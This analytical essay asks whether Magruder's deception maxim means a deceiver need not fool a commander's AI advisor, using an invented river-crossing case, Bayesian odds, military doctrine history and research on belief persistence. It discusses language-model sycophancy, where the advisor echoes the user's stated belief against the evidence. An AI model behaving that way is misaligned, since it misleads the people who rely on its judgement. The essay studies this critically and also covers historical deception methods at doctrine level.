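# Magruder's Principle and AI Advisors That Agree With Their Users

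## The question and the terms it needs

Magruder's principle is a maxim of military deception which holds that it is generally easier to keep an opponent in a belief he already has than to give him a new one. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Together, these suggest that a deceiver who has fooled a leader does not need to fool the leader's AI advisor as well, because the advisor will repeat the leader's belief back to him. This inference sounds plausible, but it combines several claims of very different strength.

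### An invented case

A general defends sixty kilometres of river with two brigades forward and one armoured brigade in reserve. The enemy can cross at a northern site or a southern one. The general expects a northern crossing because the roads are better there and the enemy used that route in the last war. The enemy plans to cross in the south, but it knows from intercepted radio traffic what the general expects, so it gives him more evidence for it. It parks dummy bridging equipment in the woods near the northern site, where drones will find it, keeps a busy radio net on the air there, and has a double agent mention a northern date to his handler. In the south it moves at night, but some traces still get out, including a drone photograph of fuel trucks on a southern track.

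On the fourth evening, the general tells a language model that his staff have connected to the day's intelligence reports that he expects the main attack in the north. He asks it to assess the threat over the next three days. The model's assessment also places the main attack in the north, citing the bridging equipment and the radio traffic. Near the end, it mentions the fuel trucks as probable resupply, and the general leaves the reserve where it is.

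The enemy here is the deceiver, the general is the principal (the person who receives the advice and makes the decision), and the model is the advisor. The dummy equipment, the radio net and the agent's story are planted evidence, false or selected information that the deceiver puts where the target will find it. A channel is any route by which information reaches the principal, so the drones, the agent and the advisor are all channels.

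*Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), a U.S. Army field manual, has its own terms for most of this. It calls the principal the "deception target" and the channels "conduits". A "filter" is anything along a conduit that aggregates, synthesises or biases information on its way to the target, which is roughly the role an AI advisor would have. The manual tells planners to aim at the decision maker, to treat the enemy's intelligence system as a way of reaching him, and to judge the result by what he does. A general who believes in the northern attack but still moves his reserve south does not help the deceiver. The manual's term for feeding an existing belief is ambiguity-decreasing deception, which leaves the enemy commander "especially certain and very wrong". Such deceptions are harder to plan than ones that merely confuse, because the planner has to know the enemy's processes and intelligence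 systems in detail. An advisor that reliably repeated its user's view would make this planning easier, since the deceiver could predict what this one filter would do without knowing much else about it.

The advisor in the case agrees with the general. It might have put the north first because he did, or because the planted evidence in the reports misled it, as it would have misled a careful analyst who had never heard his opinion. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists deception among the things that can skew the data behind military decision-support systems. To tell which explanation is right, one would give the model the same reports with the general's sentence removed, or with "south" in place of "north". If the assessment did not change, the deceiver fooled the advisor through the evidence, and the case does not support the idea that he could have succeeded without planting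 it.

Armed forces already use AI in decision support. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform, had over 50,000 users, from forward-deployed operators to the President. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes a newer programme that is closer to the invented case. According to the department, AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds", while the commanders keep every decision. Neither document shows how often a commander states his own expectation before he asks. Maven also does much that involves no conversation, such as recognising objects in images.

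Some people in and around the military have noticed the danger of AI that agrees with its users. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu) describes an article in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, which warned that sycophantic models could validate choices commanders had already made. *Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) theorises that such models worsen their users' existing biases in the short term and create excessive trust across an organisation in the long term. The river scenario adds an opponent who chooses which bias to reinforce.

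### How the advisor arrives at an answer

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Developers train it to do this on an enormous body of writing. It then builds an answer one word or word fragment at a time, basing each choice on everything before it. Most current models use a mechanism called attention, which helps them focus on the most relevant parts of their input (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example of what a model does before it has learned to behave like an assistant. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, a large model from Meta supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and calendar facts about 2009.

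The general's stated expectation and the drone reports therefore reach the model in the same form, as stretches of input. Prediction alone does not make the model treat the expectation as an opinion to test against the reports. A model can learn to make that distinction, but only if it is trained to.

Preference tuning is part of how developers turn a model that continues text into an assistant. In Lambert's outline, they first train the model to follow questions and instructions. They then collect human preferences, often by asking people which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of answer people choose. Last, they adjust the language model so that its own answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. These scores are based on what people liked. For a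 proof or a piece of software, developers can often use a program to check the answer and reward correctness directly, but they seldom have such a check for a judgement about where an enemy will attack.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe sycophancy as siding with a view the user has voiced or hinted at, even when facts or good sense point the other way. They show mathematically that preference tuning can strengthen it when human ratings favour agreement. In the river case, the advisor is sycophantic if the general's opinion moved its answer further than the evidence warranted. An advisor that puts the north first because the reports favour it is not sycophantic, even if the attack comes in the south.

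### Odds, priors and likelihood ratios

Odds are the easiest way to work out how much a photograph of bridging equipment should change the general's estimate. Suppose he starts by giving the north a 60% probability and the south 40%, with no third possibility. His starting odds on the north, called the prior, are 60 to 40, or 1.5.

Now the drone finds the equipment. What matters is how much more often he would see such a thing if the attack were coming in the north than if it were coming in the south. Say the chance is 80% in the first case and 20% in the second. Dividing one by the other gives 4, the likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem then takes a very simple form:

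new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The new odds are 1.5 × 4 = 6, or six to one. The probability is the odds divided by the odds plus one, which is 6/7, or about 86%. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 makes the belief less likely.

The 20% may be too low, though. It assumes that an enemy bound for the south would rarely leave bridging equipment in the north, but an enemy who practises deception would do so on purpose. If the general raises that figure to 60%, the likelihood ratio falls to 80/60, or about 1.33, and the odds rise only to 2. The same photograph now supports his belief less, because he thinks he was more likely to see it even if the belief were false.

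The difference matters when the southern fuel trucks appear. Suppose he would expect such a sighting 10% of the time if the attack were coming in the north and 50% of the time if it were coming in the south. The likelihood ratio, north to south, is then 0.2.

| | Equipment at face value | Allowing for decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds on the north | 1.5 (60%) | 1.5 (60%) |
| Likelihood ratio of the equipment | 4 | 1.33 |
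| Odds after the equipment | 6 (86%) | 2 (67%) |
| Likelihood ratio of the fuel trucks | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Odds after both | 1.2 (55%) | 0.4 (29%) |

The general still thinks the north is more likely than not if he takes the equipment at face value, but he expects the south if he allows for decoys. His prior and the two things he sees are the same in both cases.

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied one after another only if the ratio for each new item takes account of the items already counted. The table assumes that, once the general knows where the attack is coming, seeing the equipment doesn't change his chance of seeing the trucks. That may be reasonable for two unrelated sightings, but it fails badly if a patrol finds the same dummy equipment an hour after the drone did. The equipment is there whichever way the attack is coming, so the patrol's report has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Someone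 who multiplies by 4 a second time reaches odds of 24 to 1, or 96%, from one set of decoys. An advisor that has read the drone report and then agrees with the general can lead him into the same mistake.

### Three strengths of the echo claim

The echo claim is that a deceiver who has fooled the principal doesn't also need to fool the advisor, because the advisor will repeat the principal's belief. This claim could mean at least three things.

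The weak form of the claim is that the advisor gives the general no protection but leaves him no worse off. If he has accepted the northern story and reveals this when he asks for advice, he is just as likely to leave his reserve in the north as he would have been without the advisor.

The middle form is that an advisor makes deception easier. The deceiver needs fewer decoys or fewer corrupted channels to hold the reserve in the north with a given probability when the general has an advisor. This is true only if the advisor does some harm. It might make the general so confident that the fuel trucks no longer make him hesitate. This would be a case of automation bias, which means giving a machine's advice more weight than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, note that in severe cases people favour a system's recommendation despite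 contradictory evidence. Or the advisor might replace a staff officer who would have argued.

According to the strong form, fooling the principal is sufficient. Once the general believes the false story about the north and tells the advisor so, the deceiver no longer has to worry about what the advisor reads. The advisor will present whatever leaks out of the south over the next three days as confirmation or noise, and the general will act on his belief. For this to hold, the advisor has to follow him nearly every time, even with contrary evidence in front of it, and nobody else in the headquarters can succeed in raising the alarm. The U.S. Army calls evidence that contradicts the deceiver's story a "competing observable", and expects planners to hide it, knock out the conduit that would carry it, or accept the risk after careful analysis. If the strong form were true, planners could skip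 much of that work whenever their target consulted a language model.

Despite the labels, the strong form can hold when the middle form fails. If a fooled general leaves his reserve in the north 70% of the time, with or without an advisor, the weak form holds and the strong form fails. If he is stubborn and the figure is 99% either way, fooling him is sufficient, so the strong form holds, but the middle form fails because the model has not made the deceiver's task any easier. The middle form is a comparison, so the answer can depend on what the general would have had in place of the model. A sycophantic advisor may do little damage compared with no advice at all, but it could be a serious loss if it displaced a good intelligence officer.

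## Magruder's principle and the historical record behind it

The enemy in the river case reinforces the general's existing belief rather than trying to change it. Deception planners have long preferred this approach, and American military manuals have recommended it since the 1980s. There is less evidence for it than the manuals suggest, and much of that evidence comes from one research paper.

### The wording and the name

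"Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore", an April 1980 paper by researchers working for the CIA's Office of Research and Development, sets out the maxim that it is generally easier to induce an opponent to "maintain a preexisting belief" than to change that belief with "notional" evidence, deception planners' term for evidence of something that does not exist. It therefore advises that a planner may get further by using what the opponent already believes than by trying to change it. Daniel, Herbig and colleagues worked for the same office, and in their *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (1980), Richards Heuer attributed the effect to people's tendency to fit new evidence to what they expect.

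Magruder's principle is a modest claim. "Generally" allows for exceptions, and "easier" is only a comparison, so both tasks could be hard. Keeping a general focused on the north may be easier than shifting his attention to the south and still take a great deal of work. The strong form of the echo claim needs much more support than the principle provides.

Magruder's principle is named after John Magruder, a Confederate general in the American Civil War. Ronald Lewin, a historian who wrote about codebreaking in the Second World War, took the name from the historian Bruce Catton's account of the battle of Gaines's Mill in June 1862. George McClellan's Union army was close to Richmond, the Confederate capital, and McClellan believed the Confederate army was much larger than it was. Robert E. Lee took most of that army north of the Chickahominy River to attack part of McClellan's force. This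 left Magruder south of the river with about 25,000 men to hold off more than twice as many. Magruder marched his men about, opened fire and made sham attacks, and McClellan concluded that the Confederates were as strong as he had expected.

The CIA's researchers acknowledged in a footnote that others credit Lee or Stonewall Jackson. The U.S. Army's 2019 manual credits Magruder but does not name the battle. It says briefly that Magruder slowed McClellan's advance on Richmond by encouraging McClellan's belief that he was outnumbered. That description would fit Magruder's stand at Yorktown two months earlier just as well.

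### From a research paper into doctrine

Magruder's principle is the first of ten maxims in *FM 90-2*, the U.S. Army's 1988 manual on battlefield deception. The wording is almost the same as in the CIA paper, with "enemy" in place of "opponent". According to the manual, some of the maxims had historical evidence behind them, while others were anecdotal and "generally untested in the formal sense". The Army made a stronger claim for Magruder's principle than its source had. The CIA's researchers had concluded that their data "suggest the efficacy" of the principle, while the Army wrote that there was "ample historical evidence to confirm the truth" of it.

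Joint doctrine, which applies to all the services, also puts Magruder's principle first among its maxims. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Deception* (2006) and its 2017 successor, *JP 3-13.4*, both illustrate it with the German offensive in the Ardennes in December 1944. American forces believed that the Germans were preparing to defend, and the Germans encouraged that belief, even choosing a code name ("Watch on the Rhine") that suggested a defensive operation. By 2006, doctrine no longer included the figures from the CIA paper. The joint manuals attribute their maxims to game theory, history, social science and decision analysis, but omit the warning that some were untested. The Army's 2019 manual attributes its maxims to the same fields, but credits the CIA paper as well.

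All this still seems to be in force. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart dated 25 March 2025, lists the joint publication on military deception. The military restricts distribution of the 2017 version, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but the Army published its 2019 manual openly, and no public replacement seems to have appeared. The Marine Corps replaced its own twelve-year-old deception manual in 2024 and classified part of the new one, according to *After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine*.

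Officers still teach the maxim. Posey and Metcalf, both of the Army War College, apply it to the 1991 Gulf War in Small Wars Journal's *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (2025). Saddam Hussein expected the American-led coalition to attack Kuwait head-on, with Marines landing on the coast. The coalition rehearsed landings, broadcast fake radio traffic and set out inflatable decoys, and its commander boasted to reporters about the Marines. Meanwhile, two corps moved far into the desert to the west. Iraqi intelligence noticed fuel convoys, bridging equipment and new tent camps, but decision-makers took them for routine rotations or exercises.

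Nearly the same thing happens to the fuel trucks in the river case. It is harder to say whether the deception caused the mistake. Coalition aircraft controlled the sky, so Iraqi commanders had few ways to check what was happening in the west, and Saddam might have kept watching the coast even without the deception.

### Calais, 1944

Both Army manuals use the Allied invasion of France as their main example. The Germans thought the Allies would most likely land at the Pas de Calais. This was sensible, because it was the stretch of French coast nearest to England, Allied aircraft could cover the crossing more easily, and the Germans had planned to cross the same water in the other direction in 1940. The Allies meant to land in Normandy, well to the south-west. They knew from ULTRA, their decryption of German radio messages, that Hitler and almost all his senior advisers expected a landing at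 the Pas de Calais.

So the Allies gave the Germans more reasons to expect a landing at Calais. They invented an army group in south-east England and put a famous general, George Patton, in nominal command. They built dummy landing craft, broadcast radio traffic for units that did not exist, and had double agents report on those units to their German handlers. After the landings on 6 June, the agents reported that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack was still to come at Calais. Large German forces stayed near Calais for weeks.

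Dudley Clarke, who ran British deception in the Middle East and Mediterranean, had a stricter rule than Magruder's principle. He held that a cover plan should rest on something the enemy hopes for as well as believes. Calais fits this rule fairly well. German defences were strongest there, so if the Allies had to land somewhere, the Germans had their best chance of throwing them back at Calais. But McClellan can hardly have hoped that the Confederates outnumbered him, and by Posey and Metcalf's account the coalition exploited Saddam's fear of the Marines. Clarke's rule would exclude McClellan's case, which gave Magruder's principle its name, while a rule that required only belief would cover fears as well as hopes.

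Historians disagree about how much the 1944 deception achieved. Small Wars Journal's *A Bodyguard of Lies* (2025) recommends similar techniques for future wars, but acknowledges this disagreement about Bodyguard, the overall plan that included the Calais story. Hitler's belief in a Calais landing was less steady than the manuals suggest. In the spring of 1944 he more than once pointed to Normandy as a likely landing place, and in May the Germans sent reinforcements there. The deceivers may therefore have had to restore a weakening belief, which is harder than leaving a firm one in place. Even without the deception, a cautious German commander might have kept divisions at Calais after 6 June, because it offered the shortest route to Germany.

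The Calais story also needed the Germans to believe several new things, including that Patton commanded an army group in Kent and that a landing on the scale of Normandy could be a diversion. The deceivers had to plant these beliefs, which they used to support the older and larger belief that the main landing would come at Calais. According to a 1988 U.S. Army account, the plan threatened several places at once in its early stages, which leaves an enemy less certain, and settled on one only towards the end. Calais is a good example of how useful an existing belief can be to a deceiver, but it doesn't show that maintaining one is easy.

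### The count of battles

The CIA's researchers used a list of 232 engagements between 1914 and 1973, drawn from the work of Barton Whaley, a scholar of deception. The list includes both large strategic operations and small tactical ones. One side is known to have used deception in 131 of the engagements. The researchers then asked whether the deceiver had built on something the enemy already believed (they called such deceptions "keyed" to preconceptions) and whether the enemy was surprised.

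| | Surprise | No surprise | Share surprised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed to a preconception | 106 | 4 | 96% |
| Not keyed | 17 | 4 | 81% |

Deceptions that fit what the target already believed achieved surprise more often, but the others still did so four times out of five. That is a reason not to take the maxim to mean that beliefs seldom change.

The comparison depends on eight failures among 131 cases. If keying made no difference, we would expect one or two of those failures to be among the 21 unkeyed cases, but there were four. The researchers tested the difference with a chi-square statistic, which measures how far a table departs from what chance would produce. With a correction for small samples, the statistic was 4.86, above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the usual 5% level.

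Chi-square is unreliable with an expected count this low (about 1.3). Fisher's exact test suits the table better because it calculates the probability directly. If eight failures were distributed at random, four or more would land in the unkeyed group about 2.3% of the time (p ≈ 0.023). The result is still significant under this test, but it is fragile. If a historian re-examined one of the four unkeyed failures and decided that the enemy had been surprised after all, there would be seven failures, three of them unkeyed, and p would rise to about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

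These tests also treat every case as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Many of the deceptions come from the same war, and the same people often planned several of them.

The Army's 1988 manual reports some of these figures, but it is not a reliable source for the paper's statistics. It gives the rate of surprise as 92% when deceivers combined false alarms with other methods, and then as 100% in 23 such cases. It also gives a rate of 67% for deceptions without false alarms, which contradicts the table above, where surprise followed 123 of 131 deceptions.

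### What the count leaves out

The list contains only deceptions that ended in battle, so it omits COCKADE, a set of sham invasion threats with which the Allies tried to hold German divisions in western Europe in 1943. No invasion followed, so there was no surprise to record. The Germans were largely unmoved and kept taking divisions out of France. One part of COCKADE threatened the coast around Boulogne, close to Calais, where the Germans expected an invasion to come eventually. It is unclear whether this counts as keyed, because the threat matched the place the Germans expected but perhaps not the year. If it does, the table is missing a keyed deception that failed. Adding two such failures to the first row would raise p to slightly above 0.05.

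Hindsight is also a problem, because someone had to decide, long after each battle, what the defender had believed beforehand. An analyst who knows that an attack came as a surprise knows that the defender expected something else, and may treat that expectation as a preconception and the deception as keyed to it. If the defender saw the attack coming, the analyst has less reason to look for a false belief. This would produce a link between keying and surprise even if none existed. The remedy is to have one person code the beliefs from documents written before the battle, without knowing the result, and another person code the surprise.

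A more basic problem is that an enemy who already expects the wrong thing may be surprised even without deception. Suppose that, without deception, such enemies are surprised 90% of the time and enemies who expect the right thing are surprised 20% of the time. (Both figures are invented.) Given the rates in the table, keyed deceptions would then have raised the rate of surprise by 6 percentage points and unkeyed ones by 61. Deception would have made far more difference when it had to change a belief, even though surprise was more common in the keyed cases.

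This may not matter much to a planner who wants surprise and doesn't care what causes it. He should still prefer the enemy who is already wrong. But it matters for any claim about how planted evidence affects a belief. Measuring that effect would require comparing enemies who held the same false expectation, some of whom faced a deception and some of whom did not. The 101 engagements without known deception might help, if someone coded what the defenders expected.

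Surprise is also an imperfect sign that a deception worked. In 1941 the Germans tried to cover their build-up against the Soviet Union with SHARK, a sham invasion of southern England. They had five landing barges and ten fishing boats to carry the assault force, and the Army's 1988 manual lists SHARK among the failures. The attack on the Soviet Union in June still came as a surprise. A deception can also be believed and backfire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe an American operation in 1944 that displayed a phony build-up of tanks opposite a weakened German division. The German army commander believed the tanks were real, feared that they would overrun him, and attacked first, which the Americans had badly wanted to avoid.

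Of the 131 deceptions, 110 (84%) were keyed to what the enemy already believed. The Army took this as a sign that planners believed in the principle, which is a fair reading, but it isn't evidence that they were right. A commander may also choose where to attack because the enemy is looking elsewhere, and add a deception afterwards. Most deceptions would then be keyed because of how commanders choose their targets, regardless of which kind was easier to carry out.

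### Norway

One part of the Allied deception plan in 1944 directed German attention towards Calais, and another threatened Norway to keep the German garrison there, away from France. The Allies watched for results through ULTRA. They found no sign of a major movement of troops out of Norway before or on D-Day, and concluded that the deception was working.

The U.S. Army's 1988 manual calls this conclusion completely wrong. Hitler regarded Norway as his "zone of destiny", so he would have kept his troops there whether or not the British threatened it. The manual uses the story as a warning about feedback, several pages after the one about Calais. The two stories belong together because they describe the same kind of deception, in which the Allies wanted German troops to stay where they were, and in both cases the troops stayed.

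Suppose the garrison had a 95% chance of staying in Norway if the Germans believed in the threat. If Hitler wanted troops there anyway, the chance was also about 95% without that belief. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so seeing the garrison stay should not have changed the Allies' confidence in their deception. They read it as strong evidence because they assumed the troops would have left without the deception.

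A deceiver who tries to change a belief can more easily tell whether he has succeeded. If he persuades a general to move his reserve from north to south, he can see it move. When he reinforces an existing belief, success means that the enemy stays put, but the enemy also stays put if he ignores the deception. This may have helped the maxim's reputation, since planners who reinforced a belief could count every motionless enemy as a success.

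The manual's verdict on Norway may be too confident for the same reason. Hitler's fixation was the sort of belief that a planner following Magruder's principle would reinforce, and the deception could have strengthened it a little without visibly changing troop movements. Better evidence would be something the Germans were unlikely to do or say unless the deception had reached them, such as an intercepted intelligence estimate that listed an invented unit. The Allies had evidence of this kind for Calais, where German intelligence accepted Patton's imaginary army group as real. This makes it fairly certain that the Germans believed the story, but it doesn't show how many divisions they would have moved without it.

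The enemy in the river case faces the same uncertainty. He sees that the armoured reserve has not moved. His decoys may have kept it in the north, or the general's advisor may have, or the general may have been too stubborn to move it whatever anyone showed him.

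## Why an existing belief is easier to sustain than to change

The count of battles is weak evidence for Magruder's principle, but there are other reasons to expect it to hold. A sensible person gives weight to what he already has grounds to believe, so new evidence has to outweigh the old. People also handle evidence badly, often in ways that protect what they already think. And once an intelligence agency has published a view, its staff have their own reasons to stand by it. These explanations differ in how much deception they would allow, and they may not all apply to a machine.

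### A target with no bias

A more confident general than before might think an attack has an 80% chance of coming in the north and a 20% chance of coming in the south, so his prior odds on the north are 4 to 1. The attack is in fact coming in the south, and some true evidence of this leaks out. He would be three times as likely to see this evidence if the attack were coming in the south than if it were coming in the north, so its likelihood ratio, north to south, is 1/3. His odds on the north fall to 4 to 3, or 57%, so he still thinks the attack is more likely to come there.

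The general will still expect the attack in the north as long as the deceiver's planted evidence leaves the odds above 1, which takes a likelihood ratio above 0.75. Evidence that the general ignored completely would have a ratio of 1, so the decoys can be suspicious enough to point slightly towards the south without changing his mind.

Suppose instead that the general gives the north only a 20% chance, and the enemy has to convince him of it. The same leak lowers his odds from 0.25 to 1/12, so the planted evidence needs a likelihood ratio above 12 to raise them above 1.

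| | General starts at 80% north | General starts at 20% north |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds on the north | 4 | 0.25 |
| Odds after the leak | 1.33 (57%) | 0.083 (8%) |
| Ratio the planted evidence must exceed | 0.75 | 12 |

Changing the belief takes a ratio sixteen times as high as sustaining it. This equals the ratio of the two prior odds (4 divided by 0.25), because the leak is the same in both cases and cancels out. The general's caution cancels out too. If he moved his reserve as soon as the south reached one in three, the thresholds would be 1.5 and 24, which still differ by a factor of sixteen.

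The general makes no mistake in either case, and a given piece of evidence multiplies his odds by the same amount wherever he starts. The deceiver's only advantage is that in one case the general already starts on the side of the line the deceiver wants. Magruder's principle therefore applies even to a perfectly unbiased reasoner.

Suspicion doesn't remove this advantage. If the general decides that the enemy would put decoys in the north whichever way he was coming, the decoys have a ratio of 1. That is too low for an enemy who needs 12, but enough for one who needs 0.75.

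This advantage runs out, however, as more leaks reach the target. A second leak, independent of the first and equally strong, would lower the confident general's odds to 0.44, and the planted evidence would then need a ratio above 2.25. After a third leak, it would need a ratio above 6.75. An unbiased target gives up his belief once enough true evidence reaches him, so a deceiver who relied on priors alone would still have to guard against leaks.

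A prior can also affect which sources a reasonable person trusts. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new agent is reliable and always reports the truth, and a 50% chance that he is worthless and guesses at random. He reports that the attack will come in the south. He would say this 75% of the time if it were true and 25% of the time if it were false, so his report favours the south by 3 to 1, like the leak above. The general should lower his estimate for the north to 57%, and the chance that the agent is reliable from 50% to 29%. If the agent had said "north", the chance that he is reliable would have risen to 62%.

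A general who believes the spies who agree with him can look biased to an observer even when his reasoning is correct. A deceiver who runs double agents can exploit this reasoning, because an agent can earn trust by reporting what the target already expects.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that fitting new information to an existing theory is not necessarily irrational, since no theory explains every observation and a few facts that don't fit are not enough reason to abandon a well-supported one. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande found that a star seemed to have moved, assumed he had made an error, and so missed the planet Neptune. Jervis thought we should not be too quick to condemn Lalande. Jervis also compared Winston Churchill with Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister who tried to appease Hitler. Both men fitted each Nazi action into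 what they already believed. Churchill was right about Hitler, but in Jervis's view he was no more open-minded about the evidence than Chamberlain.

It is therefore hard to tell whether a target who was fooled reasoned badly. One would need to know how much weight each report deserved before anyone knew the outcome. CIA's *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* proposed a similar approach of replaying past crises with only the evidence available at the time and using Bayes' theorem to compare the hypothesis of an imminent attack with that of no attack.

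### What people do with evidence they don't expect

Jervis nevertheless thought that decision-makers are more often too closed to new information than too open to it. Richards Heuer went further in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981), arguing that people's ability to rationalise contrary evidence is "easily sufficient" to outweigh the leaks that deception planners fear. On this view, the deceiver still has the advantage after two or three leaks. Heuer pointed out that Barton Whaley had studied 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception and found warnings of some kind in all of them.

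Part of the argument rests on experiments about perception. Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, including some impossible ones such as a red spade. People took longer to recognise the impossible cards and sometimes mistook them for ordinary ones. Once they had correctly identified one, they spotted others much faster. In another experiment, people who first saw a blurred picture had more trouble identifying it later, even when it became clearer. Heuer concluded that an intelligence analyst who has followed a problem from its vague beginnings may be worse placed to understand it than a policymaker who arrives late and sees better evidence first.

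Fuel trucks on a southern track are more ambiguous evidence than a red spade, because they could mean several things. Jervis expected beliefs to have more influence when the evidence was ambiguous and when people were more confident in their theory, and both conditions are common in war.

The CIA's *Theorem for Prediction* describes an experiment in which college students watched someone draw poker chips and stated their odds after each draw, so that researchers could compare those odds with the correct ones from Bayes' theorem. Heuer, citing Ward Edwards's review of such research, reports that people do not change their estimates enough. He connects this with anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting figure.

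This could greatly increase the deceiver's advantage. Suppose, as an invented example, that the general treats every likelihood ratio as if it were its square root, so 9-to-1 evidence moves him only as far as 3-to-1 evidence should. The deceiver then needs a ratio above only 0.19 to keep him expecting the north, but one above 48 to change his mind. The gap between these thresholds grows from sixteenfold to 256-fold, even though the general discounts evidence for both sites equally.

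Jervis proposed that people can also fit contradictory information into an existing belief more easily if it comes bit by bit, because each piece is small enough to dismiss or treat as an exception. Heuer found the same problem in the American intelligence community's review of its work before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Analysts had hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's and had not considered the accumulated evidence as a whole.

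Suppose ten independent reports each favour the south by only 1.3 to 1. Together they favour it by almost 14 to 1, enough to lower the general's confidence in the north from 80% to 22%. If he dismisses each report as too weak to matter when it arrives, he is still 80% confident after the tenth. Each dismissal is only a small error, but by then he has discarded nearly all the information.

People can also gain confidence in a belief from evidence that should not affect their confidence. In April 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the ships to try to break out into the Atlantic, and took the ships' course as confirmation. But ships heading to invade Norway would have set out on the same course. Jervis used this case to show how people overlook that evidence consistent with their own theory may be just as consistent with another. A strong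 prior cannot explain this mistake, which the Allies later repeated about the German garrison in Norway.

Whaley's ten cases in which an attacker's detailed plans reached the enemy beforehand are harder to interpret. The enemy accepted all five fabricated plans and rejected four of the five genuine ones. Heuer took this as a sign of how often people see deception where there is none. But deceivers write false plans to be believable, and attackers often choose their real plans because the enemy does not expect them, so even an unbiased target might have done nearly as badly.

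### When the deceiver has to change a belief

Sometimes the enemy can only attack where the general expects him, and has to draw the general's attention elsewhere. Heuer advised starting with strong and obvious evidence, so that the target has to take the new possibility seriously, and then quickly following it with more. He advised against starting with minor clues and saving the dramatic one for last, because by then the target may have missed, forgotten or misread the earlier ones.

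An ideal Bayesian who remembered every report would reach the same odds whatever order the reports came in, because each report multiplies the odds and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Heuer's advice is useful only against people who forget things or who judge each report by what they believe when it arrives. If the order of the evidence changes a target's conclusion, his prior alone doesn't explain the difference.

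### The double agent the Germans kept

Heuer's most extreme example of a belief that resisted evidence comes from the Second World War. The British decided to let the Germans catch one of Britain's double agents, a Belgian seaman, by filling his reports with blatant mistakes. They reasoned that the Germans would then expect all British double agents to be run this badly and would trust the others more. But the Germans went on treating him as loyal, and the British eventually dropped the case.

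This could easily be the kind of rationalisation that Heuer describes. A German officer who was sure of his agent could explain each mistake as carelessness or bad luck. But it could also be reasonable. If the officer assumed that the British were competent, he would expect a controlled agent to send plausible reports, so crude ones would suggest that the British were not controlling the agent.

The officer's own interests may have mattered too. An officer who recruited a spy in Britain gained prestige and sometimes money, and would lose both by admitting that the spy was false. After the war, the British found evidence that some German intelligence officers had deliberately ignored doubts about other agents because a disloyal agent was more useful to them than none. Heuer distinguishes cognitive biases, which affect even people with nothing at stake, from biases caused by self-interest or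 a person's role in an organisation, but it is unclear from his best story which kind affected the officer.

Heuer noted that once an analyst has put a judgement in writing, both he and his organisation also have an interest in maintaining it. Jervis warned of a deeper attachment, in which an organisation's identity depends on a particular view of its opponents. He thought the CIA had come to see the cold war in a way that emphasised the need for its own specialities, espionage and covert action.

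A view can survive in this way even if few people still hold it. Each analyst may privately put the north at 50%, while the daily estimate stays at 80% because nobody wants to be the one to withdraw it. A new team with no stake in the old estimate could change it without any new evidence, and bringing one in would be a good test of this explanation.

Such tests are scarce. In his chapter on organisations in Daniel and colleagues' report, Ronald Sherwin argued that the usual target of a strategic deception is an intelligence organisation, which then influences a group of decision-makers. He applied four theories of how organisations work. Each suggested factors that might matter but needed more data than the historical cases could provide.

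### Later research on changing minds

Heuer acknowledged that most of his evidence came from laboratory experiments, and that it is hard to show that a particular bias caused a particular historical mistake. He had repeated several of the experiments with intelligence analysts, but only as informal classroom demonstrations.

Psychologists later proposed an even stronger form of resistance, the backfire effect, in which correcting a false belief makes people hold it more firmly. If this were common, true evidence leaking out of the south would help the deceiver. In the best-known example, in 2005, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave people a correction of the claim that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Conservatives who read it became more likely to believe the claim.

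The backfire effect has held up badly. *Processing political misinformation* reports that conservatives updated in the right direction when Nyhan and Reifler tried again in 2006, and it found no backfire in two experiments of its own. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter also found the effect to be rarer than researchers had thought. Flynn and Li, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, summarise their work as showing that people are more likely to use new information to update their beliefs than to argue against it. Nyhan (2024), in *Uncertain podcast on backfire effect persistence*, refers readers to his article explaining why backfire does not account for the durability of political misperceptions.

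There is also little evidence that a correction can backfire simply by repeating the false claim and making it more familiar. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences* identified only one clear demonstration, an unpublished study of a flyer about flu vaccine. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, tried and failed to reproduce a later finding of this kind.

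But people often go on relying on false information after someone has corrected it, which Ecker and colleagues call the "continued influence effect". Heuer had earlier cited an experiment with a very similar result. People tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and received made-up scores. The experimenters then told them that the scores had been fixed in advance, but the participants' impressions of their own ability persisted. Heuer concluded that a double agent's reports could continue to influence a target who knew the agent was false.

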